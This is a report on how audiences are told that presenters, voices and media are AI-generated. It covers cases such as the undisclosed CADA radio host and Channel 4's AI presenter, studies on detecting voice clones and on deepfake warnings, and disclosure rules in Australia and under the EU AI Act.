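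People who were aware of the notice recognised advertising better than mixed groups did (correlations of 0.40 and 0.21, respectively). Boerman's dissertation, *This program contains product placement* (2014), likewise treats awareness as a precondition for any effect. Some of this gap may be due to differences between viewers, because people who notice a caption are probably also better at noticing a placed product.

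Notices helped children and adolescents far less than they helped adults. The correlation between a notice and recognising advertising was 0.30 among adults and 0.02 among minors. Younger viewers know less about advertising, and a notice can only remind people of what they already know.

### Advertisements and machines

Recognising an advertisement differs from recognising a machine, because viewers who have spent their lives around advertising often don't need the notice. Two studies of magazine advertisements styled as articles found that labels did not help readers identify them, and one study suggested that most readers could tell from the content. In the eye-tracking experiment, students who saw no notice still scored 4.17 out of 7 for agreeing that the episode contained advertising. Viewers prompted by a caption can also check it against the brand name visible on screen.

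When a notice says a voice is synthetic, a listener can't confirm it by ear if the voice is good enough. None of the product placement experiments tested whether people keep believing a notice they can't confirm. Experiments on labelled AI video come closer, but their viewers only watch and don't interact with the AI.

The two kinds of notice also disclose different facts. A sponsorship notice reveals a motive, so people may reasonably discount what they hear. An AI notice reveals what the speaker is, which by itself is no reason to distrust a call to book a restaurant table. Eisend and colleagues found that the damage sponsorship notices do to brands has shrunk, while their effect on recognition has held steady. That change is good for advertisers but may leave viewers slightly less protected. A similar decline in resistance to AI callers might just mean that people no longer mind them.

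The findings about noticing probably apply best to AI notices. An unexplained symbol in the corner of a chat window has much the same problem as the PP logo. The findings on resistance apply least well. If a company tested its AI notice only by asking whether customers still liked the service, it would learn almost nothing about whether they knew they were talking to a machine.

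## AI presenters on radio and television

For about six months, the Sydney radio station CADA ran a weekday music show hosted by a synthetic voice without telling listeners. Channel 4 waited until the closing moments of a 2025 documentary to reveal that its presenter was an AI. OFF Radio Kraków, a Polish public radio channel, announced its three AI presenters when it launched them in October 2024. Australia has since adopted a rule that would cover the Sydney show, but a station could comply without telling listeners on air.

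### Six months of "Workdays with Thy"

The radio station CADA belongs to ARN, one of Australia's largest radio companies. It played hip hop from 11 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays with a host named Thy, whose web page showed a photograph of a young woman. In 2025 the journalist Stephanie Coombes received a tip that Thy did not exist.

*Meet Thy*, an article in Coombes's newsletter The Carpet, describes how she checked whether the host was a real person. She found no surname, biography or social media account, and the photograph appeared on only two web pages, both belonging to the company. When she tuned in one Friday, the host never spoke. In recordings of earlier shows, a "rather mechanical-sounding" woman announced the coming songs just before the top of the hour, with "old school Beyonce" one day and "old school David Guetta" the next. Coombes laid one recording over the other, and the host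 sounded identical in both. She still allowed a slim chance that Thy was a person. The Australian Financial Review later confirmed that the host was AI-generated.

Most of this evidence came from outside the broadcast. A casual listener heard only a few sentences an hour and had no reason to compare one day's with another's. Coombes thought the voice sounded mechanical, but she was listening for a machine. WorldDAB's *CADA tops DAB+ listening in Sydney* (2025) reports that the station gained 14,000 listeners in a ratings survey that closed before the news broke. The synthetic host evidently didn't drive the audience away, although the ratings don't measure how many people had noticed that the host was synthetic.

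In a response printed by the trade website radioinfo, ARN said it had been "trialling AI audio tools on CADA using the voice of Thy", whom it described as a member of its team, and that the trial had "reinforced the unique value that personalities bring" to radio. ARN did not explain in the statement why it had kept the trial from listeners, and no Australian rule required it to tell them.

An accurate notice would have been harder to write than it sounds, because ARN had cloned the voice of a woman in its finance department. Lee (2025), in *'Tokenistic and backwards'*, quotes ARN as saying the name, photograph and voice were all hers, but a source told Coombes that she goes by a different name. Accounts also differ on who wrote the words. According to radioinfo, AI generated both the content and the voice, but The Carpet's *Radio's Most Cynical AI Experiment Just Got Exposed* describes people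 typing every sentence for software to read aloud.

Teresa Lim, vice-president of the Australian Association of Voice Actors, wanted a disclaimer every time the AI presenter's voice aired: "this is AI. She is not real." That would have corrected listeners' main mistake, thinking that a presenter was talking, but it would have been slightly wrong because the voice belonged to a real employee. "You're hearing a computer copy of a colleague's voice" would have been more accurate, though it wouldn't have told listeners who wrote the script.

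ElevenLabs, whose software cloned the voice, requires organisations that use its services to power AI agents to tell users that they are "interacting with AI rather than a human". The policy arguably did not apply to the music show, because nobody could interact with Thy.

### A reveal in the last minute

"Will AI Take My Job?", an edition of Channel 4's documentary series "Dispatches", aired at 8 p.m. on 20 October 2025. It pitted people against AI tools in medicine, law, fashion and music. A presenter narrated the film and seemed to report from several locations. At the end, the presenter told viewers, "Because I'm not real. In a British TV first, I'm an AI presenter." The presenter added that AI had generated its image and voice, and that it had not been on location.

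The wording of this notice is hard to fault because it names the technology and what it produced, and corrects the false belief that a reporter had visited those places. Channel 4 said that the film complied fully with its AI guidelines, which commit it to telling audiences when it uses AI, and that the reveal ensured viewers understood the stunt.

The reveal could reach only viewers who were still watching. A viewer who switched off at 8:40 had no reason to doubt that the reporter was human until the newspapers or a friend explained. People who streamed the film later may have known from the start because of headlines such as TheWrap's *Surprise! AI News Anchor Hosts UK Channel 4 Special on AI Taking*.

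There is a reasonable case for waiting until the end to disclose the AI presenter. Viewers who knew from the first minute would have watched for odd blinks and stiff hands, and many would have concluded they could always spot a fake. Louisa Compton, Channel 4's head of news and current affairs, said the stunt was a reminder of how easy it is to "hoodwink audiences" when they cannot check what they see. Viewers probably learn this better by being fooled for an hour than by reading a caption.

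Channel 4's announcement gives no figure for how many viewers mistook the AI presenter for a human, and the presenter said in its closing speech that some might have guessed. A researcher could have estimated the number by showing a test audience the film, stopping it a minute early, and asking who the presenter was.

Even if the lesson worked, viewers had watched the whole investigation believing that a journalist was conducting it. To correct that, they would have had to recall an hour of television and work out which parts depended on someone having been there. Experiments on sponsorship notices have produced conflicting results on whether a late notice changes people's opinion of what they have already watched, and they concerned a brand rather than factual claims. In this film the damage was probably small, because a contest between a doctor and a chatbot has the same result whoever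 introduces it. It would be much larger in a film whose presenter claimed to have seen a prison cell or spoken to a witness.

The reveal therefore worked better as a demonstration than as a disclosure. Compton said Channel 4 would not make a habit of using AI presenters. That is sensible, because a second film with the same twist would mislead viewers for another hour and teach them little.

### An announcement at launch

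OFF Radio Kraków disclosed from the beginning that its presenters were AI-generated. ABC News' *Polish radio station replaces journalists with AI 'presenters'* quotes the channel's description of its relaunch as the first Polish experiment in which the journalists were "virtual characters created by AI". Each of the three presenters had a personality, interests and an AI-generated portrait, and the channel hoped they would attract younger listeners.

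The experiment was supposed to last up to three months but ended within a week. The channel had let its human journalists go a few weeks earlier, and one of them, Mateusz Demski, started a petition against replacing people with AI. More than 23,000 people signed, according to ABC News' *Polish radio station abandons use of AI 'presenters' following outcry*. The Polish protest was mainly about jobs, and secretly replacing the same journalists would hardly have pleased the signatories more. The protest is therefore weak evidence that broadcasters do better by hiding their use of AI, even though CADA did not disclose its own and lasted six months.

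Soon after its relaunch, an AI-run Polish radio station broadcast an invented interview with Wisława Szymborska, a Nobel Prize-winning poet who died in 2012. Notes from Poland's *Polish broadcaster shuts down AI-run radio station after a week following backlash* (2024) reproduces a post from someone who complained during the broadcast that nothing indicated that the voice was AI or that the words were not Szymborska's. Marcin Pulit, the station's editor-in-chief, maintained that it had always clearly marked AI content.

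Pulit and the listener who complained could both be right if Pulit was describing what the station provided and the listener was describing what they heard. The station might have labelled the programme on its website or at the start, and the listener might have tuned in halfway through.

A listener who knew about the AI presenters could still have been mistaken about the guest. Radio stations often build programmes from archive recordings, so it would have been reasonable to assume that an AI host was introducing genuine tape of the poet Szymborska. Her comments on a recent Nobel Prize would have shown that the tape wasn't genuine, but only to people who remembered that she was dead. The foundation that bears her name had authorised the programme, which settled the question of permission but didn't help listeners understand what they were hearing.

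### Whether listeners can hear the difference

Disclosure would matter much less if people could recognise a synthetic voice by ear. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested whether they can, using clones from ElevenLabs, the company behind CADA's host. They cloned the voices of 220 American speakers and played short clips, half of them real, to 300 people recruited online. Each person first heard two examples of each kind, then judged the clips one at a time.

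| Type of clip | Correct answers | Listeners who did no better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Real voice | 67.4% | 9.7% |
| AI clone | 60.8% | 21.0% |

Guessing would have given 50%. People did somewhat better on longer clips and on unscripted speech. The clips averaged about five seconds, roughly the length of a song announcement, and a music host usually reads from a script, so CADA's listeners heard some of the speech that is harder to identify. But they also heard the same voice every day, and the experiment did not test the effect of repeated listening.

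In a second test, 304 other people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical participant judged them to be the same person in 83% of the pairs. A colleague from ARN's finance department who tuned in might well have recognised Thy's voice as a coworker's and thought the coworker was presenting.

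Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, reached a similar result in Britain. Two groups of 50 listeners each rated 40 human and 40 AI voices reading single sentences. The AI voices were clones for one group and voices invented by ElevenLabs' software for the other. The clones could sound as real as the human voices. Listeners rated some of the AI voices as more trustworthy than the human ones, so a synthetic voice doesn't necessarily make people wary. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from every recording, as a radio producer could, which may have made the human speakers sound less human than usual.

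Barrington and colleagues cite three earlier studies with accuracy of 70%, 73% and 80%. Those studies did not use the best commercial cloning tools of the time. The lower scores in Barrington and colleagues' test fit the idea that cloning has improved, although the studies differed in other ways. Lavan and colleagues collected their data in October 2024, so listeners would probably find today's voices harder still.

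The people who had to pick out AI voices in these tests also knew that some were artificial. Suppose a suspicious radio listener judged 1,000 hosts as accurately as Barrington's participants did, and that 50 of the hosts, an invented figure, were synthetic:

50 synthetic hosts × 0.608 ≈ 30 correctly suspected  
950 human hosts × 0.326 ≈ 310 wrongly suspected

Only about one in eleven of the hosts this listener suspected would be synthetic. A host's voice alone is therefore a poor way to tell listeners that the host is synthetic, and human presenters also have reason to want a better one, since they can be wrongly suspected.

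### What the Australian code requires

In Australia, the broadcasting industry drafts its own codes of practice, and the regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), registers a code if it considers the safeguards adequate. ACMA's *Artificial intelligence in media* (2026) lists AI-generated radio presenters as a growing use of the technology. The first rule on disclosing such presenters is section 11 of Commercial Radio & Audio's *Commercial Radio Code of Practice* (2026), which took effect on 1 July 2026.

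The section applies when an AI-generated synthetic voice hosts a news programme, or any other programme that a station schedules at least once a month. The station must then provide "appropriate transparency" in one or more of these ways:

1. during the episode or a later one
2. on a website or social media channel belonging to the programme, station or company
3. in any other way that the station considers appropriate

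The code sets no frequency for this notice and no wording. It is much more exact about other notices.

| What the audience should know | When or how often |
|---|---|
| A feature programme has an explicit sexual theme | Before it starts and every hour during it |
| An advertisement is an advertisement | At the time of the broadcast |
| The code exists | On air at least once a week, in varying programmes and at varying times |
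| A synthetic voice is the host | Unspecified, and not necessarily on air |

CADA's show ran for four hours a day, five days a week, for about 26 weeks. A warning at the start and every hour, as for a programme about sex, would have meant four a day, or about 520 in all. Under section 11, a line on the show's web page might have been enough, though that page invited people to listen "while you are at work, driving around, doing the commute", when it is hard to read a website. Stations must tell listeners on air every week that the code exists, but they do not have to say on air that a host is synthetic.

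ACMA had already identified this weakness in the code's rules on corrections. Those rules let radio stations correct factual errors in a later episode or on a website, and ACMA (2025) objected during the review that people who heard the error might never hear the correction. It wanted corrections to be made close to the error and to reach the same or a similar audience. The AI section lists almost the same options but is looser in one respect. If a station corrects an error by some other method, that method must be appropriate in the circumstances, whereas for a synthetic host it is enough that the station considers the method appropriate. ACMA could still argue that an obscure web page is not "appropriate transparency", since the section opens with that phrase.

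Section 11 covers only a programme's host and expressly excludes other content, including weather, traffic, music and advertisements. Leaving out traffic reports makes some sense, because a driver needs to know which road has flooded and may not care who reads it out. But a human presenter could also interview a synthetic poet, as the Kraków channel's AI characters did, without triggering section 11. Nor would the section apply to a single special with a synthetic host, unless it was news. Another section forbids programmes that simulate news or events in a way likely to mislead or alarm, which might cover the worst cases.

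The code also covers only broadcasts, so it does not protect people when they listen to radio stations online. In 2024, 31% of Australians aged 25 to 54 did so in a given week, up from 15% in 2021. Nerida O'Loughlin, ACMA's chair, wants stations to extend the safeguards to on-demand streaming voluntarily and expects that new regulation may be necessary if they don't.

In *Artificial announcers to be outed in radio rule refresh*, Dudley-Nicholson quotes Simon Kennedy, the president of the voice actors' association, who called the rule "not close to good enough". He wants a law requiring stations to tell people whenever they are not listening to a human. His members lose work to synthetic voices, most obviously in the advertisements that the code exempts. They therefore have an interest in making such voices awkward to use, but the argument for telling listeners doesn't depend on that interest.

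ACMA's reasons for the rule support part of his case. In ACMA's *AI disclosure required under new commercial radio rules*, O'Loughlin says that listeners want more transparency about AI and that the new rules will help them make more informed decisions about their listening. People can't decide whether to keep listening to a synthetic host based on a notice they may hear next week. The rule does make a secret trial like CADA's a breach, and a notice on the website would have saved Coombes from having to investigate, but this helps journalists and regulators more than people listening in a car.

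An on-air notice can take very little airtime. "I'm Thy, CADA's AI host" takes about two seconds, or eight seconds over a four-hour show if the station plays it hourly. The host that Coombes heard spoke only just before the hour, so an hourly notice would nearly have met Lim's demand for a disclaimer every time the voice aired. Listeners who tuned in late would also learn the host's name and that it is AI in the same sentence.

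In an ACMA (2026) interview, the regulator's chief AI officer, Samantha Yorke, said that the rule doesn't stop stations from using synthetic hosts and that ACMA would love to see other industries copy the disclosure. Commercial television would be an obvious candidate. The industry submitted a revised code in 2025, but ACMA refused to register it because the safeguards were inadequate. ACMA's *Broadcasting industry codes of practice*, a register from before the radio code took effect, still lists the 2015 television code, which has no rule on AI presenters.

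## Experiments on labelled AI content

People often can't tell by ear that a voice is synthetic, so they depend on being told. Several recent experiments tested how people respond when they are told that content is synthetic. Most used video, images or text rather than voices, and the labels in some were hard to miss, so the results mainly concern what happens after somebody notices a label.

### A confession that viewers knew was fake

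In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made two fake video confessions to test whether a warning cancels the effect of a fake video. In one, a local official called John Carter, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admits taking a bribe. In the other, a vegan influencer called Amelia Palmer admits she was seen eating meat. Both people are fictional, so participants knew nothing else about them.

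Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", followed by a short explanation of the term. Afterwards, everyone rated whether the person was guilty and whether the video was a deepfake, on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), and explained both answers in their own words. The midpoint was labelled "impossible to say", which is the sensible answer about guilt for someone whose only evidence is a fake.

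Experiments 1 and 2 used the Carter video, with 175 and 275 Americans respectively. Experiment 3 used the Palmer video, with 223 people in Britain. For comparison, some people in the first two experiments saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out Carter's confession.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw the deepfake after the warning | 75 | 34 | 50 |
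| Share of them who believed it was a deepfake | 69% | 82% | 60% |
| Share of them who judged the person guilty because of the video | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Same judgment without a warning | not tested | 86% | 88% |
| Same judgment when noise hid the confession | 12% | 10% | not tested |

The warning helped. In Experiment 2, it removed about half of the video's influence, if the 10% who heard only noise are the baseline. But about half of the warned viewers still held the confession against the person.

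Those viewers may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at warned viewers who said that the video was a deepfake. Of these, 54% in Experiment 1, 45% in Experiment 2 and 50% in Experiment 3 still judged the person guilty because of the video. (The figure for Experiment 2 includes people who saw a vaguer warning.) Knowing that the confession was fake made surprisingly little difference. Across the three experiments, 64 of the 129 viewers who knew (50%) judged the person guilty because of the video, compared with 45 of the 70 warned viewers (64%) who thought it was real or weren't sure.

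One reason for caution is that John Carter is fictional. Participants asked whether he is guilty might have answered as they would about a film character, who can be guilty even though the scenes are staged. Clark and Lewandowsky could not rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested it. If some of the 64 judged Carter as a character in a story, the experiments overstate how hard it is to disregard a fake.

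A larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), confirmed the basic result in two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Everyone read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched an AI-generated witness accuse a local politician of being the driver. A deepfake warning lowered viewers' ratings of the politician's guilt, but the ratings stayed well above those of people who saw no video. In the second experiment, a narrator introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the fraud convictions together removed only about half of the video's effect.

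These larger groups address the worry about small samples, but the politician was also fictional, so the worry about how people understood the task remains. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study with a similar result, in which fact-checks did not fully repair the damage to the politicians the videos targeted.

### Why knowing is not enough

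Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and they found it long before deepfakes existed. For example, inadmissible evidence can sway jurors even after a judge tells them to ignore it. Spearing and colleagues favour an explanation based on the mental model, or working account, that people build of an event. If viewers disregard the witness, their account of the hit-and-run no longer identifies the driver, and they may prefer a bad explanation to none.

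That explanation fits the accident better than it fits John Carter, because without the video there is no bribe to explain. His case may have more to do with how convincing it is to watch somebody confess. When viewers explained why they thought a video was fake, more of them pointed to something in the video, such as a visual defect, than to the warning (62% against 42% in Experiment 1, and 80% against 20% in Experiment 3). They apparently relied more on what they saw than on the warning, so warnings may work less well on fakes without visible defects.

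*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that a source label gives an item's category but no evidence about the item itself. A viewer who reads "deepfake" still has to infer that the confession has no bearing on Carter's guilt, and then set aside the impression it made. The five steps from notice to understanding end when someone remembers the notice at the moment of decision, but these viewers were influenced even though they remembered it.

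### Arguments that an AI wrote

Learning that AI wrote an argument may give readers no reason to discount it. If a message gives good reasons for paying college athletes, those reasons are equally good whoever wrote them.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, ran an experiment on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each read a message by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies. The researchers picked policies on which few people have firm views, so that the messages had a good chance of persuading readers. They told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and told a third nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

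Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The AI label informed people very well, since 94.6% of those who saw it believed that an AI had written the message, compared with 31% of those who saw no label. Yet it barely affected persuasion:

- Compared with no label, the AI label changed support by +0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96).
- Compared with the human label, it changed support by −1.04 points (−2.89 to 0.80).

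At the lower end of the first interval, the AI label would have reduced a message's effect by 1.73 points, less than a fifth of its average effect. A small penalty relative to a human expert is harder to rule out. When the researchers dropped participants who didn't believe their label, that gap grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance, and among older people it was 3.13 points. However, most proposed rules would label AI messages and leave human ones unlabelled, so the comparison with no label matters more.

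The label "expert AI model" may have helped the AI, because it suggests competence and "AI-generated" does not. Other studies have found a penalty for AI labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. But people can call an argument weak and still move towards its conclusion, and Gallegos and colleagues measured how much people's views changed.

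### Images in a news feed

An "AI-generated" label describes how an image was made, but people scrolling through the news mostly want to know whether the story is true. The label can mislead them if they take it as an answer to that question.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues at CISPA, a German information security centre, and two partner institutions examined this confusion. They showed 24 posts to 1,354 people, about half from the United States and half from the EU. Each post combined a true or false claim with a human-made or AI-generated image, and participants said whether they believed the claim. A control group saw no labels. A second group saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of every AI image, and a third group saw the same labels but with one in three posts mislabelled.

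| Type of post | Correct answers when labels were in use |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | More |
| True claim, AI image | Fewer |
| False claim, human-made image | Fewer |
| True claim, human-made image | No significant change |

Participants seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false, and the lack of one as a sign that it was true. People rejected false claims with AI images slightly more often when the image had a label (84.9% of the time) than when it didn't (82.1%). In 1,000 such judgments, the label would prevent about 28 of 179 mistakes.

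To measure how well people told true claims from false ones overall, the researchers used a statistic called sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims a person accepts, and F is the share of false claims they accept. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, so someone who accepts true and false claims equally often has a sensitivity of zero. Average sensitivity was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For a person with no leaning towards either answer, that is the difference between about 59% and 58% correct. The drop was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), so it is safer to conclude that labels didn't help overall than that they did harm.

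The result also depends on the mix of posts. Half of the AI images in the survey illustrated true claims, and the researchers wrote those captions themselves because they couldn't find enough real examples on fact-checking sites. In a feed where most realistic AI news pictures accompany false stories, treating a label as a sign that the story is false would be a fairly good rule of thumb. The rule would become less reliable as honest publishers used more AI illustrations.

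Participants relied on the labels but didn't trust them much. In the group whose labels were all correct, 67% thought they had seen an unlabelled AI image, and 49% thought they had seen a label on a human-made one. Even so, 76% of the people who saw labels wanted them on real platforms.

### What happens to unlabelled content

Once people know that a platform labels some content, they can read meaning into a missing label. Researchers first described this as the implied truth effect in studies of fact-checking, where readers assumed that a headline without a warning had passed a check. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

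Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested whether labelling some AI images makes people believe unlabelled images more. They showed 877 German Instagram users six authentic and six AI-generated or altered pictures, and asked whether each event had really happened. In two of the three groups, half of the AI pictures had a label. Labels lowered belief in the labelled pictures by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.27 standard deviations) and raised belief in unlabelled pictures by 0.019 (0.057 standard deviations), about a fifth as much.

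This may be less of a problem than it sounds, because belief rose by 0.024 for authentic pictures, where more belief is correct, and by only 0.011 for unlabelled AI pictures, an increase that was not statistically significant. The study was too small to show whether the two increases differ.

The side effect would matter more on a platform that misses most fakes. Suppose it labels one fake in ten, and that the estimates above hold regardless of how many labels people see:

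1 labelled fake × 0.092 = 0.092 less belief  
9 unlabelled fakes × 0.011 = 0.099 more belief

At that rate the labels would slightly increase total belief in fakes. The 0.011 is uncertain, so the true break-even point could be quite different, but the calculation shows why even a small side effect matters when labels are rare.

In the CISPA survey, labelling had the side effect of making false claims with human-made images more believable. The platform had correctly left those images unlabelled, but participants apparently took the missing label as support for the caption. A study of headlines by Altay and Gilardi, which Höltervennhoff and colleagues discuss, found no such effect. In Slattery and Tiedge's experiment, labels on staged television stories did not make viewers doubt the unlabelled ones.

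A general warning has a different side effect, in that it spreads doubt. In Experiment 2, Clark and Lewandowsky told some viewers only that deepfake videos exist. The warning did not make them more likely to think the video was fake, but it lowered their average rating of Carter's guilt from 2.14 to 0.73 when they saw the deepfake, and from 2.18 to 1.49 when they saw a genuine recording of an actor. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings. A notice such as "Some of our calls use AI" could similarly make listeners suspicious of every caller.

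### Wording, icon, position and detail

*Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) compared ten labels that differed in tone, icon and colour, position, and level of detail. The wording ranged from alarming terms such as "Fake" to neutral ones such as "Synthetically generated". Each of 911 people rated eight social media images, four of them real, shown with one of the labels or with none.

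Labels made people significantly more likely to believe that an image was AI-generated or edited. People's trust in a label depended on its design, but labels did not significantly change whether people said they would like, share or comment on a post. Each label group saw its label on all eight images, including the real ones, so someone who believed every label would have been wrong about half of them. The experiment therefore measures how much labels change belief, not whether they make people more accurate. It also tested each design as a whole, so it is hard to attribute a result to the icon or the position alone.

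The evidence on wording is better. Earlier research described by Gamage and colleagues found that people connected "AI-generated" most consistently with content made by AI, whereas "Manipulated" and "Not Real" worked better for misleading content. But in the German experiment, "AI-generated" and "Misleading" lowered belief by almost exactly the same amount. Participants may have reacted to seeing a label without thinking much about its words, although the text under "Misleading" also mentioned AI.

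More detailed labels have mixed effects. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), added detail made labels seem more transparent but didn't change engagement. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a study in which detailed notices about AI in news led readers to check sources more but trust and subscribe less, even though they preferred the detail. Readers who check sources are using the notice, though a publisher might see the lost trust and subscriptions as a failure.

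### Two readings of the results

*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on labelling under EU law, reviews studies of AI content labels. Some found that labels help people recognise AI content, while others found that labels don't cancel its harmful effects and can distort what people believe about other content.

Lawmakers require labels partly to protect people from deception. On the pessimistic reading, labels fail at this, because a label has not protected John Carter if half of those who know his confession is fake still think he took the bribe. Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that regulators should consider removing or prohibiting such videos.

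On the other reading, labels inform people, as they are meant to, but were never able to neutralise influence. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, nearly everyone learned from the label who had written the message, but the label did not make the message less persuasive. Sponsorship notices likewise informed people without making them more resistant to persuasion.

The second reading seems right for most AI presenters and callers, because people need to know what they are dealing with. The first is stronger for faked evidence, where any remaining influence harms the person in the video. But some results are poor even on the second reading. Between 18% and 40% of the viewers Clark and Lewandowsky warned did not accept that the video was fake, so a prominent warning just before it failed even to inform them.

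### Spoken disclosures

Few experiments have tested spoken AI disclosures, and most recent work on synthetic voices does not measure whether listeners understand a notice. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested people on 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, and on average they did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones. They relied on hesitations, pauses and emotion, which current systems can imitate. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) lists labels about a recording's origin among the cues that affect how easily voice deepfakes fool people. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested systems rather than listeners, checking whether voice and text systems identify themselves as AI when a user asks.

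The video experiments may overstate how readily people would accept a spoken notice. Most viewers who recognised the confessions as fake cited something they had seen, and a person on the phone hears only a voice. How easily people can tell that a voice is fake may also depend on its accent. Spearing and colleagues gave their AI-generated witness a British accent in one video and an Indian accent in another. British participants found the British version more obviously fake and less reliable, perhaps because they could hear flaws more easily in a familiar accent. If so, listeners would need a notice most when a synthetic voice has an accent they rarely hear.

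But a spoken notice could be easier to believe in one respect. Clark and Lewandowsky's warning appeared to come from a social media platform, and viewers may have doubted the platform's judgment. A caller that says "I'm an AI" is describing itself, and a human would rarely have a reason to say that except as a joke.

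## Laws that set when and where an AI notice appears

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires AI systems to identify themselves to the people they talk to. A company whose phone agent opens with "I'm an AI" is doing what the law requires. Article 50 also requires labels on AI-generated content, the duty named in the headline of Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU for companies* (2026). The two duties fall on different companies.

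### Providers and deployers

A provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, must design the system so that people who interact with it learn that it is an AI. A deployer, which uses an AI system professionally, must disclose that a deepfake is AI-generated or manipulated.

The company that sells the restaurant booking agent is a provider, so it has to build the agent to identify itself as AI, whoever the customer is. A radio station that clones a colleague's voice to host a music show, as CADA did in Sydney, would probably be the deployer of a deepfake if it broadcast in the EU. The European Commission gives a podcast that clones its regular presenters' voices as an example of a deepfake. If listeners could phone in and talk to the cloned host, both the provider's duty and the deployer's duty would apply.

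Making the provider responsible avoids a problem British regulators found in "The Connection", where the executive producer could have added labels but apparently didn't know that scenes were staged. A provider always knows that its system is an AI, but it may not know whom the system will deal with, since a customer can send an agent almost anywhere. The Commission therefore says such an agent should identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person.

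The deepfake duty has more gaps. A broadcaster that only transmits a deepfake someone else made is not a deployer, and neither is a private person who posts one for fun. The Commission strongly encourages broadcasters and platforms to keep existing labels, but Article 50 doesn't require them to add missing ones.

A company that breaks either duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or, for small companies, whichever is lower). The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

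### The latest moment for a notice

Under both duties, people must receive the information clearly "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure". This deadline applies to each person separately, so if the restaurant manager takes the phone from the waiter halfway through the call, the agent has to identify itself to the manager too.

Channel 4's AI presenter revealed that it was AI in the closing moments of a documentary, which would have missed this deadline by most of an hour if EU law had applied. OFF Radio Kraków's announcement at launch came early enough, but it would not have informed listeners who missed it.

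The Commission says that if a deployer can foresee that some people will miss the beginning, a notice at the beginning "does not adequately inform those persons", and the deployer should repeat it later where possible. The American rule on recorded material requires an announcement only at the beginning.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 June, gives details of where to put a deepfake label. Six independent experts led the drafting, and the European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show another way that they comply. The Code covers deepfakes and some published text, but not how chatbots and phone agents identify themselves.

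| When the notice appears | Deepfake video | Deepfake audio without a picture |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Label on the picture | Short spoken disclaimer |
| At regular intervals | Label, where possible | Reminder, where appropriate |
| After interruptions such as advertisements | Label | Reminder, where appropriate |
| Throughout | Encouraged, where possible and appropriate | No equivalent |

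The label on a video should appear where nothing covers it, such as the top right corner, and stay long enough for people to notice it in normal viewing. The drafters wanted repeated labels partly because people cut clips out of longer videos. A clip from the twentieth minute has no label unless one was showing then. This is a good argument for keeping the label on screen throughout, which the Code encourages but does not require.

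The minimum for audio is weaker than it looks. In 1938, CBS announced "The War of the Worlds" at the start and again on both sides of its station break, about 35 minutes later. A signatory that gave one disclaimer at the start and another after each interruption could follow almost the same schedule. People who tune in at random moments between two notices wait half the gap on average:

35-minute gap: 35 ÷ 2 = 17.5 minutes  
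10-minute gap: 10 ÷ 2 = 5 minutes

Reminders every ten minutes would therefore have cut the average wait by more than two-thirds. Under the Code, reminders should come at "regular intervals" of unspecified length. A commercial station with frequent advertising breaks will give several notices an hour anyway, while a station without advertising could give just one and argue that reminders were not appropriate.

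### Whether the notice has to be spoken

Summaries of the Code differ on whether it requires audible disclosure. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, writes that signatories can use it "as an additional method". According to eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*, audio must include a spoken disclaimer, repeated in longer formats.

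The Code treats deepfakes that people can see separately from audio alone. For visible deepfakes, a spoken notice is optional and must accompany a visual label. For audio alone, the basic requirement is a short, plain-language disclaimer at the beginning. If the listener has a screen, for instance in a car, the deployer must also show a label there.

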